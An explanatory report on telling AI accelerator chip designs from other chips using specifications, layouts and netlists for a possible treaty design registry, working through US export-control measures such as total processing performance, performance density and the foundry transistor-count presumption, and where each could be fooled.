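# Telling AI accelerator designs from other chips using layout and netlist data

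## Chip design files and what a treaty registry would hold

An integrated circuit, or chip, starts as a set of computer files. A design company writes the files, and a foundry (a company that fabricates chips designed by others) uses the last of them to make the patterned plates that print the circuit onto a wafer. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would track or limit AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, but not most other chips. An inspector under such an agreement would have to determine whether each design file describes an AI accelerator or another kind of chip, such as a phone processor, a network switch chip or a games console chip.

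A design registry would be a record, open to treaty inspectors, of every chip design sent for fabrication. Inspectors could use it to check early on whether a design is for an AI accelerator. No such registry exists, so the evidence on whether one could work is indirect. It comes from US export-control practice, the reverse engineering of finished chips, and the specifications that chip companies publish.

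Inspectors have reason to start from design files because finished chips are so hard to read. Harack, Trager and colleagues report in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that no known technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying it. An examiner can strip a chip layer by layer under a microscope, but this destroys the chip and leaves some doubt about whether the next one off the production line is the same. Inspectors could search and measure a file as often as they liked, but they would need separate proof that the chip matches the file.

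### From specification to photomask

The multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit, a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, is a good component to follow through the stages of a design. AI chips contain enormous numbers of MAC units.

Design starts with a specification, a document in words and figures that gives the chip's intended operations per second, number formats, memory, clock speed and power limit. Anyone in the chip industry could tell from it within a minute whether the chip is for AI. But the circuit designed later may not match the specification.

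Engineers then write the design in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code describes how numbers move between the chip's registers (small stores that hold a value from one tick of the clock to the next) and the operations performed on them along the way. At this stage the MAC unit can be a single line, such as `acc <= acc + a * b`. That line might sit in a module called `mac_unit`, inside a larger one called `matrix_array` that gives the array's dimensions at the top. The names, comments, module boundaries and arithmetic are all readable. Engineers usually specify the intended clock speed, and so the length of each tick, in a separate constraints file.

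Next, a synthesis program translates the code into a netlist, the list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of small ready-made circuits, called standard cells, for the chosen process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 nm or 5 nm). The program replaces the asterisk that stood for multiplication with gates. An 8-bit multiplier in its textbook form becomes 64 AND gates and 56 adders, and synthesis programs rearrange even those to make the circuit faster or smaller. The program also removes comments and gives most internal wires serial numbers for names. It may dissolve module boundaries too, since doing so often allows a smaller or faster circuit. The netlist still contains the complete logic of everything built from gates, so an analyst could in principle work back to the multiplication. However, memory blocks and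 circuits licensed from other companies often appear as closed boxes with only their connections showing.

Placement gives every gate a position on the die (one piece of silicon cut from the wafer), and routing draws the wires between gates. The software also adds cells to strengthen signals on long wires and a branching network to distribute the clock, so the final netlist differs somewhat from the one from synthesis. Once the wire lengths are known, software can compute how long a signal takes along each path between registers, and the slowest path limits how fast the clock can run. Engineers keep these results in timing files.

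The layout describes the geometry of every layer of the chip as shapes with coordinates and layer numbers, usually stored in a GDSII or OASIS file. A repeated block is typically drawn once, with a list of positions for its copies, although a designer can expand that list and lose the structure. Areas and distances are exact, but most of the information about what the shapes mean is lost. Signal names remain only where someone left a text label, and the only sign that two shapes belong to the same wire is that they touch. Layer numbers mean little without the foundry's key, and the file doesn't give the clock speed.

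Software can rebuild a netlist from these shapes. Design companies routinely do this before they release a layout, to check that it matches the original netlist. They have that netlist to compare against and the cell library to interpret what they find. An inspector with only the layout would get a very long list of unnamed transistors.

The photomasks come last. They are the plates through which light prints each layer. The foundry distorts the shapes on them to cancel distortions from the optics, and at advanced nodes it splits some dense layers across several masks. The circuit is the same as in the layout but harder to read, so masks would add little to classification. They would be useful to an inspector because they are so close to the silicon.

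### What makes a chip an AI accelerator

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum of products. A chip computes these sums quickly by running many multiply-accumulate (MAC) units at once, which designers pack into regular blocks called matrix-multiply arrays. Nvidia's version is the tensor core. Google uses systolic arrays, which are grids in which each unit passes numbers to its neighbours.

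*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. It rates the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Each multiply-accumulate (MAC) counts as two operations, so with a clock of about 1.83 billion ticks per second (1.83 GHz), the chip must complete roughly 270,000 MACs per tick. The layout doesn't give the clock speed, so someone who counted its MAC units perfectly would still not know whether the chip ran at 1.83 GHz or at half that speed, which would halve its rating.

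A large model's parameters do not fit on the die, so the chip has to stream them in from memory. Data-centre accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory placed beside the processor in the same package and joined to it by a very wide connection. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. The chip also needs fast links to other chips, because developers train the largest models on thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training a model places much greater demands on these links than running a finished one.

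None of these features is unique to AI chips. Graphics chips for games have thousands of MAC units, and many have tensor cores too. Network switches have very fast links, some scientific processors use HBM, and phone chips now commonly include a small matrix-multiply array. An AI accelerator combines large amounts of matrix-multiply hardware, HBM and link bandwidth. The difference is one of degree, so any legal threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

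### Why treaty proposals need the distinction

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows most clearly why it matters whether a chip counts as an AI chip. Article VI requires monitoring of AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. Every sale needs authorisation and tracking, even between member states. Other advanced chips, meaning those made at 28 nm or a more advanced node, move freely between members. Two wafers from the same production line could therefore fall under different rules. Article VIII also restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so a design file might itself be evidence of a violation, even before anyone had made a chip from it.

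It is less settled how anyone would recognise an AI chip. The draft's definition covers circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and hardware that its owners could effectively repurpose for AI, and it leaves the precise wording to an annex. The first part depends on what the chip was designed for, which no layout records. The part about repurposing would probably include many graphics chips, because it depends on what the hardware can do.

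In their commentary, the drafters concede that "there isn't a bright line" and prefer to count computing capacity instead. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s comes under monitoring if its chips could train or run AI models, whatever their makers call them. This is a sensible way to regulate data centres, but the classification problem remains, because somebody still has to work out how many H100s an unfamiliar chip is equivalent to, and production monitoring starts at the foundry, when there is no cluster to measure.

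The same commentary describes current AI chips as "easily differentiated" from products such as smartphone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply components. It also describes a chip's function as difficult to discern from outward characteristics. These claims are compatible because the identifying features are inside the package, so they can be looked for in the design but not from outside the sealed component. Even the design of the processor die gives only indirect evidence about memory, because HBM sits on separate dies. For HBM, the processor's file contains only the interface circuit (PHY) at the die's edge, which exchanges signals with the memory.

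*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most definite test, using the criteria of US export controls: total performance, performance density, or marketing for data-centre use. US rules express total performance as total processing performance (TPP), which weights a chip's peak arithmetic rate by the bit length of its numbers, and performance density as TPP divided by die area. Companies already have to apply these criteria, which is an advantage over an annex that has yet to be written.

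Scher and Thiergart adopt these criteria only "for the sake of simplicity". In an appendix, they point out that regulators had already revised the criteria because AI chips are hard to define. They also warn that large numbers of gaming chips might one day be used together for serious training runs, and they leave a full analysis of which chips should count to later work. The marketing criterion would also need evidence from outside the design file, because a layout is identical whichever market the company sells into.

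Other proposals assume that the parties can tell an AI chip when they see one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical agreement with three duties:

- States ensure that cutting-edge AI chips on their territory have certain design features, including a unique identifier.
- States notify an international organisation of the chips' existence, locations, technical specifications and identifiers, and do the same for the machines that make them.
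- States keep chips of data-centre quality in production sites, data centres, storage or elimination facilities, or in time-limited transit between them.

Baker offers the scheme to show that methods with nuclear precedents could verify such duties, and does not recommend it as policy. In a footnote, he leaves open exactly which types of chip inspectors would monitor. Still, the first two duties go some way towards a registry. Inspectors would need to know something about a chip's design to confirm that it has the required features, and the accounting duty already has states handing over technical specifications. The scheme also includes "design information verification", a term from nuclear inspection that refers to the layout of buildings rather than chips. Inspectors would use it to find secret rooms in chip factories and data centres.

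Inspecting the factories would not fill the gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspections to determine "the quantity and nature of chips produced". Inspectors could work out an upper bound on quantity from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and how advanced the chips could be from the type of machine. They might also pull sample chips partway through production to check for any control mechanisms the agreement requires. But a line that can make accelerators can also make phone chips, so inspectors could not tell from the machines or floor area which of the two it was making.

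*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that AI chips can be recognized. Its rules concern the use of thousands of "high-end AI chips", and it focuses on checking what those chips compute. It comes closer than the other proposals to discussing design files when it describes an open research problem called hardware design attestation, which means checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its hardware description code. The purpose is security, since a hidden flaw in the hardware could defeat every check that relies on it. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of mutual evaluation of chip designs to make sure that mandated mechanisms are present.

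Solving the attestation problem would also help with classification, because an inspector who could trust the code could read the chip's function more or less directly. But the problem is on a list of research problems by Baker and colleagues, who found that most of them were getting little or no work as of early 2025.

### Three levels of access

Harack and colleagues use "registry" to mean a list of individual chips and their owners, much like a vehicle register. A design registry would have one entry per design, and a single entry might cover millions of chips. Some countries also register chip layouts, but to protect intellectual property. The natural time to make an entry in a design registry is tape-out, when the design company releases its finished layout to the foundry.

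The files in a registry entry would determine what inspectors could learn, so states would bargain hard over which ones to include. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to any verification that exposes the design and fabrication secrets of leading firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, the largest foundry. Three outcomes seem worth planning for.

Under specification access, the registry holds only the figures the company declares for process node, die area, peak arithmetic rate in each number format, clock speed, and memory and link speeds. These cover nearly everything needed to apply a legal test, but the company is their only source. Inspectors could check whether the figures are consistent with each other and whether they resemble those of known chips, but they would need other evidence to verify them further.

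With layout access, inspectors would also receive the GDSII or OASIS file and the foundry's key to its layers. They could then measure the die area themselves, search for the regular blocks that arrays and memories form, and examine the edges of the die for interface circuits. They would still have to rely on the declared clock speed.

Netlist access adds the final netlist, the cell library needed to interpret it, and the timing files. Inspectors could use these to trace the logic of a suspected MAC unit, determine the bit width of the numbers it multiplies, and calculate its intended clock speed. The actual speed may differ, because timing calculations apply to a stated voltage and temperature, and a company may sell the chip at a lower speed or run it faster with better cooling.

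Hardware description code stays outside all three levels. It would make classification far easier than any of the other files, but it is also what a rival could most easily adapt for another foundry, and companies would presumably fight hardest to keep it private. Even netlists would be hard to obtain. A foundry usually receives the layout and little else about how the circuit works, so a registry could collect layouts from a handful of foundries but would have to get netlists and timing files from every company that designs chips.

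## Total processing performance and the other quantities to estimate

Inspectors would use whichever files a registry held to estimate a few numbers and compare them with a legal limit. No treaty has set such limits. The closest thing in force is entry 3A090 of the US Commerce Control List, which covers goods that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that writes and enforces export controls, gives the full entry in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The entry's technical notes define total processing performance (TPP) exactly.

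### The definition of TPP

The formula is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, as the industry does, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the rate on a data sheet. That rate is given in TOPS or, for floating-point numbers, TFLOPS, both meaning trillions of operations per second. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits.

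The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication, regardless of the length of the running total. A tensor core that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32 bits therefore counts as 16-bit. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the values calculated for them. The bureau asks for the highest rate theoretically possible, and assumes that this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its literature.

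Only the rate for dense matrices counts toward TPP. Some chips can skip half the multiplications when enough of the entries are zero, and companies often advertise the doubled rate. For example, the data sheet for Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, gives 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, with a note that this assumes sparsity. The dense rate is half that, 989.5 TFLOPS, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832. Someone who missed the note would get 31,664.

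Bit length matters less for the H200. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is the same. At 64 bits, which scientists use for simulations, its 67 TFLOPS give a TPP of only 4,288.

The definition doesn't make clear whether "all processing units" includes general-purpose arithmetic units. The figure of 15,832 for the H200 covers only its tensor cores. Its general-purpose units can perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which would add 2,144 to the total. Analysts normally leave these units out. The choice makes no difference for the H200, which is far above the basic thresholds, but a treaty annex would need to settle the question for chips close to a limit.

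### Performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die in the product made on a process node with non-planar transistors, which foundries build as upright fins or stacked sheets at roughly 16 nm and below, instead of flat on the silicon. Memory dies and companion dies made at 28 nm therefore don't count. A company could lower its density by adding modern logic silicon that does very little, but not by adding cheap older silicon. The H200's processor die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.

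The entry has two tiers for processors, with two ways into each:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

A large exception covers chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which fall outside both tiers unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

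These thresholds appear unchanged as of December 2026. The latest major revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It deals mainly with data centres that rent out computing power, the countries that need licences, and what foundries must presume about their customers' chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to the TPP or density limits.

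For data-centre chips with a single die, the density limit usually matters more than the better-known TPP limit of 4,800. Dividing 4,800 by the density limit of 5.92 gives about 811 square millimetres, and a chip with a smaller die reaches the density limit before it reaches a TPP of 4,800. Nearly all single-die chips are smaller than this, since lithography machines can't normally print a die larger than about 858 square millimetres. A 600-square-millimetre data-centre chip enters the upper tier at a TPP of 3,552, and a 300-square-millimetre one at 1,776. Below about 270 square millimetres, the chip must instead reach the minimum TPP of 1,600. The limit of 4,800 mostly affects products with several dies and games chips, which are exempt from the density test. An inspector would therefore need to know the die area about as accurately as the arithmetic rate.

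### The January 2026 line for China

Until 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to send chips above these limits to China with a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the standard kind of working memory, and the bandwidth figure covers both HBM inside the package and ordinary memory chips outside it. It excludes memory that the chip reaches over a link to other devices if that link already counts towards the chip's "interconnect bandwidth".

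The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 qualifies easily, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is much closer to the limits. AMD advertises 1,307 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which makes a TPP of about 20,900, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The bureau appears to have set the limits so that this chip would qualify. If an inspector overestimated its TPP by half a percent, the chip would be wrongly disqualified.

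Here the bureau requires tests instead of relying on estimates. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment and confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package are no higher than the exporter stated. This is a useful precedent for a treaty, but testing needs finished chips, and a design enters the registry before any are made. A test also shows only how fast a chip ran in the laboratory, so the laboratory might not find out if the maker had capped the speed in software.

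### From a threshold back to a number of MAC units

An exporter calculates a chip's TPP from the rate on its data sheet. An inspector with a layout works in the opposite direction, starting from a TPP limit to find how much arithmetic hardware a chip would need to reach it.

If each MAC unit completes one operation per tick of the clock, the peak rate is the number of units times the clock speed. A TPP of 4,800 at 16 bits requires 4,800 ÷ (2 × 16) = 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. At 1.5 GHz, that takes 100,000 MAC units. In general:

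MAC units = 500 × TPP ÷ (bit length × clock speed in GHz)

At 1.5 GHz, the main limits translate as follows:

| TPP | 16-bit MAC units | 8-bit MAC units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 33,000 | 67,000 |
| 2,400 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 4,800 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 21,000 | 437,500 | 875,000 |

The table also shows why a mistake about bit length can be fairly harmless. If an inspector mistakes an array of 100,000 8-bit units for one of 50,000 16-bit units, the TPP still comes out at 2,400. Getting the number of units right but their width wrong would be worse, since the estimate would then be off by a factor of two.

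### What each level of access reveals

Besides the number of MAC units, their bit length and the clock speed, the inspector needs the share of units that work in the finished product, the die area and the memory bandwidth. The three levels of access differ considerably in how many of these quantities an inspector could determine without relying on the company's claims.

| Quantity | Specification access | Layout access | Netlist access |
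|---|---|---|---|
| Number of MAC units | Follows from the declared rate and clock speed | Estimate from the size and repetition of the arrays | Countable, except inside closed blocks |
| Bit length | Declared | Rough guess from the size of each unit | Traceable through the logic |
| Clock speed | Declared | Declared only | Calculable for a stated voltage and temperature |
| Enabled units | Declared | Upper limit only: all units on the die | Upper limit only: all units on the die |
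| Die area | Declared | Measurable | Measurable |
| Memory bandwidth | Declared | Width of the interface measurable, speed declared | Width and intended speed, if the interface is not a closed block |

These entries follow from what the files contain, and no one has tested them. Die area is the only quantity that an inspector could measure from the layout with near certainty, although a product with several dies would require several files. Even with the netlist, the number of enabled units is uncertain, because companies routinely switch off part of a die. An H100 uses 132 of its 144 blocks that contain tensor cores, so an inspector who counted them all would overestimate the number in use by 9%, which seems tolerable for most purposes.

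### Why clock speed is the weak point

The clock speed is a worse source of error because it multiplies the whole estimate. Google's TPU v4 runs at 1.05 GHz, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, runs at up to 2.52 GHz. A layout with exactly 100,000 16-bit MAC units would have a TPP of 3,360 at the TPU's speed, well below the limit of 4,800, but 8,064 at the gaming card's speed.

An inspector could try to estimate the clock speed from the layout. Designers who want a fast clock put fewer gates between one register and the next, so the spacing of the registers is a clue. To get a number, the inspector would have to know how fast the foundry's transistors switch and rebuild the netlist from the layout, which is more or less a slower way of getting netlist access.

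Even the timing files don't show how fast a chip will run, since its owner can run it faster than the timing calculations assume. The US definition avoids this problem by using the manufacturer's highest claim. That works for export control, where a company that understates its chip's performance loses customers who want a fast chip. Under a treaty, a state might be both designer and customer, so it could declare 1 GHz to the registry and run its chips at 1.8 GHz.

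A cautious inspector could assume a clock speed that few accelerators reach, perhaps 3 GHz. At that speed, a chip with fewer than about 16,700 16-bit MAC units stays below a TPP of 1,600, and so below every limit in the entry. This would clear many small chips without timing data. It would not help with chips that have between, say, 50,000 and 150,000 units, which are the most likely to cause a dispute. Drafters could instead write a standard clock speed for each process node into the treaty. The TPP estimate would be less accurate, but it would no longer depend on the company's declaration.

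### An older measure for computers

Export controls on computers relied on peak arithmetic performance long before AI chips became a concern. They use a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP), given in "weighted teraflops". For each processor, the exporter counts the floating-point additions and multiplications per clock cycle, multiplies by the clock speed, and applies a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a type of supercomputer processor that works on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The machine's APP is the sum over all its processors.

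APP requires the same two facts as TPP, operations per tick and clock speed, but it counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. That was reasonable when the worry was simulations of nuclear weapons and aircraft, but it makes APP almost useless for AI, which mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. An accelerator with no 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. With a weight of 0.3, the H200 scores about 20 weighted teraflops. Nvidia's later B300 is several times faster at low-precision AI work, but it scores about 0.4 because Nvidia removed nearly all of its 64-bit hardware.

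TPP corrects this by accepting any bit length and weighting the rate by that length. But a similar problem could arise in the opposite direction as AI moves to shorter numbers.

### Peak arithmetic as a treaty measure

The best argument for TPP is that it depends on hardware. A company can rename a product or change its software, but the number of MAC units is fixed once the foundry has made the chip. TPP can also be summed across chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restricts data centres that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 758 H200s) to Chinese companies and some others. A treaty could use the same unit in the registry, at the foundry and in the data centre. Companies already calculate TPP for their export licences. A US tariff that took effect in January 2026 also uses performance limits, which Covington (2026), another law firm, describes as similar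 but not identical to those in the licensing rule for China.

The rule's history also gives some reason to keep the arithmetic test separate from others. The first version of entry 3A090, in October 2022, generally applied only to chips that combined a high arithmetic rate with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, left the arithmetic rate nearly unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, partly to simplify the calculations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced those criteria with the present two tiers, which do not depend on link speed.

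Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its performance density is about 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic throughput but 83% of its memory bandwidth, which neither TPP nor performance density measures.

The H20 is a much better chip than its TPP suggests, at least for running models. To produce one word for one user, a chip has to read essentially every parameter of a conventional language model from memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and requires one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, so the chip performs about one operation per byte. In the time it takes to read a byte, the H200 can perform about 206 operations and the H20 about 37, both far more than this job requires. Serving many users at once uses more of that capacity, because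 the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all their requests. Even so, memory is often the bottleneck. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, citing its memory and link bandwidth. The January 2026 threshold for China includes memory bandwidth alongside TPP, which suggests that the bureau no longer considers arithmetic a sufficient measure by itself.

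For training, where arithmetic is more often the limit, TPP is a better guide. But its weighting by bit length is crude. It treats one 16-bit operation as equal to four 4-bit ones, although a 16-bit operation needs more than four times the hardware of a 4-bit one. A textbook 16-bit multiplier has 256 AND gates and a 4-bit one has 16, so sixteen 4-bit multipliers use as many gates as one 16-bit multiplier but have four times the TPP. Real chips gain less, because wires and registers don't shrink as fast. The B300 has a TPP of about 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. Whether it is really 50% more powerful at 4 bits depends on how much of the work developers can do with 4-bit numbers, which has been changing from year to year. For this reason alone, a fixed limit in a treaty would need regular revision.

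The calculation doesn't fit some chips well. The entry also covers field-programmable devices, whose circuits users configure after purchase, and in-memory processors, which do arithmetic inside the memory and may have no separate MAC units to count. The peak rate is still a legal quantity for these chips, but an inspector could not get it by counting units in an array.

The same die can pass or fail the test of whether a company "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres, depending on which card it is sold in. Nvidia uses its AD104 die, which measures about 295 square millimetres, in both the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a games card. From Nvidia's published rates, the L4 has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 6.6, which puts it in the upper tier. The games card is faster, with a TPP of about 2,600, but falls outside the entry. Both would have the same layout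 and netlist in a registry.

If a treaty kept this test, inspectors would need sales material, customer lists and perhaps records of where the cards ended up. They would also miss the large clusters of games chips that Scher and Thiergart worried about. Without the test, the same limits would bring millions of games cards under the treaty. A physical feature such as HBM would not separate the two groups for AD104, since both cards use ordinary graphics memory. Drafters could instead apply only the flat limit of 4,800 to every chip, whatever its market. That would exempt the L4 but still cover the largest games cards. Inspectors could apply this limit from design data if they trusted the clock speed.

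## A first screen by process node, die area, transistor count and memory

Foundries that use American technology already do much the same job as treaty inspectors would. A customer sends a layout, usually without timing files, and the foundry has to decide whether the chip falls under entry 3A090. Since 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given foundries a quick screen that doesn't require an estimate of TPP. It uses transistor count, the presence of HBM and, since 2025, the process node.

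### From a warning sign to a presumption

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Red Flag 19 to its list of warning signs for exporters. The flag applied to any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whatever performance the customer claimed. Nvidia's A100, the company's main data-centre chip from 2020, has 54 billion transistors, just above the threshold. When a product raised the flag, the foundry had to ask about the buyer, the use and the destination. If the answers didn't resolve the concern, it had to ask the bureau for an opinion or apply for a licence.

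By January 2025 the bureau had decided that the flag wasn't enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the performance limits, and the flag didn't help foundries with those orders. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a packaging company to build it into a product above the limits.

The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, belongs in the upper tier of entry 3A090 and is meant for data centres. It needs a licence unless it can rebut the presumption, and the 2025 rule allowed three ways to do so:

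- An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, for instance in a data sheet, and the figures fall below the upper tier.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished product is below a transistor limit.
- A packaging company on the bureau's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

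The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Alphabet, and the list of packaging companies had 24. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, and must not have a parent in China. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes on to the bureau. From April 2026, designers were to keep this status only if they applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026.

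The transistor limit is 30 billion for the finished product, counting all its dies. Products without HBM get a higher limit of 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule omits 2028, so on a literal reading the limit for these products drops back to 30 billion that year. A later paragraph of the same note contains a worse mistake. It requires foundries to presume control when the count is *below* 30 billion, although the Bureau of Industry and Security uses "exceeding" in its explanation of the rule. The Bureau reprinted both passages unchanged in February 2025 while correcting something else. The intention is clear enough, but in a treaty annex, a state could exploit either mistake as a loophole.

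### Why the bureau did not rely on design files

The bureau's reasons bear directly on whether a design registry could work. It wrote that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing confidential material such as a design file, even when the foundry also packages and tests the chip. It also wrote that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from such a file. A customer's own statement was a poor substitute, because companies trying to evade the controls might misstate what their chips could do. The bureau therefore preferred measures that someone could verify. The foundry knows the node immediately and can establish the transistor count by contacting the packaging company.

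The bureau's brief statement seems to be the closest thing to an official judgement on classifying chips from their files, and it is discouraging. However, the bureau cites no trial in which engineers failed to assess performance from a layout, and it was considering a foundry serving a paying customer, with little time or incentive to investigate. A treaty could remove the contractual obstacle by obliging designers to permit the analysis, but the technical obstacle would be harder to remove because a layout does not include the clock speed.

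The bureau's preferred measures would be useful to inspectors even if the registry held only declared figures. A foundry has to know the node to make the chip and the die area to lay out the wafer, so it could confirm both figures independently of the designer. With the layout, inspectors could check the area themselves. They could also check the node by comparing the spacing of the transistor gates with the spacing typical of the declared node, which is roughly 57 nanometres for TSMC's 7 nm process and 51 for its 5 nm process.

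### Calculating the transistor count

The approximated transistor count is the transistor density of the node times the area of the die. The bureau defines density as the number of transistors that a foundry can fabricate per square millimetre at that node, but gives no figures. Analysts commonly estimate about 91 million for TSMC's 7 nm process and 138 million for its 5 nm process. With those densities, a die reaches the various limits at these areas:

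| Approximated count | Die area at 7 nm | Die area at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 110 mm² | 72 mm² |
| 30 billion | 330 mm² | 217 mm² |
| 35 billion | 385 mm² | 254 mm² |
| 40 billion | 440 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 50 billion | 549 mm² | 362 mm² |

At 16 nm, the older end of the range, the density is only about 29 million transistors per square millimetre, so the largest die that lithography machines can normally print would have about 25 billion transistors. No single die at that node can reach 30 billion, so the 30 billion test matters there only for products that join several dies.

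The area limit depends on the estimate of transistor density. Some published estimates for the 5 nm process are as high as 171 million transistors per square millimetre, which would lower the limit from 217 to 175 square millimetres. A treaty would need an agreed table of densities, because otherwise each foundry could choose the estimate that suited its customers.

Even with an agreed density, the formula usually gives a transistor count well above the true one. For example, Nvidia's H100 has an 814-square-millimetre die made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm process. The formula gives 112 billion transistors, which is 40% more than Nvidia's published figure of 80 billion.

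Most of the gap arises because analysts calculate density by assuming small logic gates packed edge to edge. A fast chip needs many larger gates, which switch more quickly but take up more room. The circuits that drive signals off the die need even larger transistors. Placement software also spreads gates apart where wires are crowded. Blocks of on-chip memory can be denser than logic, but not by enough to make up the difference in the H100.

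The bureau acknowledges that the formula may overestimate the transistor count and treats this as a safe error. If the estimate is under the limit, the true count almost certainly is too. For what it calls edge cases, the bureau also lets the foundry estimate the count from the layout file with standard design verification tools, which identify a transistor wherever a gate crosses a strip of active silicon. The bureau therefore accepts the design file for counting transistors, though not for judging performance. Designers often draw one strong transistor as several strips side by side, and the bureau doesn't specify whether that counts as one or several, so the result still depends on the convention used.

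Counting transistors from the layout is more accurate than estimating them from die area, but it could make the screen worse. Google's TPU v4, a 7 nm accelerator with HBM, has a die of just under 600 square millimetres. The area formula gives about 55 billion transistors, far above the limit, but Google's published count is 22 billion, well below it. The chip performs 275 TFLOPS at 16 bits, for a TPP of 4,400 and a performance density of at least 7.3, which puts it in the upper tier. If an unknown company had designed the same chip, a foundry that counted its transistors from the layout might well have cleared it. For a first screen, die area seems to be a better guide than transistor count.

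### How much performance fits under the limit

The bureau considers it "very unlikely" that a product below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That was reasonable for the accelerators on sale in 2025, nearly all of which had large dies. However, a rough calculation shows that it is physically possible for an advanced AI chip to fall below the limit.

The H200 has a performance density of about 19. A 217-square-millimetre die with the same performance density would have an approximated transistor count of exactly 30 billion and a TPP of about 4,200, more than two and a half times the 1,600 at which a chip this dense enters the upper tier. The margin is smaller at 7 nm. The A100 has a performance density of about 6, so a 330-square-millimetre die built like it would have a TPP of about 2,000, which is only just in the upper tier.

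These figures assume that performance shrinks in proportion to area. A small die would probably do somewhat worse, because memory and link interfaces would take up a larger share of its area. Even so, the margin at 5 nm is wide enough that a competent team could presumably design a controlled chip that passes the transistor test. Passing removes only the presumption that the chip is controlled. The chip is still controlled if its actual performance exceeds the limits, but the foundry would have no particular reason to check.

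A treaty that used the screen to clear chips without further examination would need a limit below 30 billion transistors. At the H200's performance density, a 5 nm die reaches a TPP of 1,600 at about 82 square millimetres, or 11 billion transistors by the area formula. Many phone processors have more than that, so inspectors would need another way to clear them. Inspectors could instead keep the 30 billion limit for chips with no sign of HBM and examine every smaller design that has an HBM interface. This would catch typical small accelerators, but not those that use ordinary graphics memory, such as Nvidia's L4.

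HBM works better as an additional reason for suspicion than as a requirement. The 2023 flag required it, so a chip with 60 billion transistors and no HBM did not trigger the flag. The foundry also might not know whether a chip will have HBM, since a packaging company can add it after the die leaves the factory.

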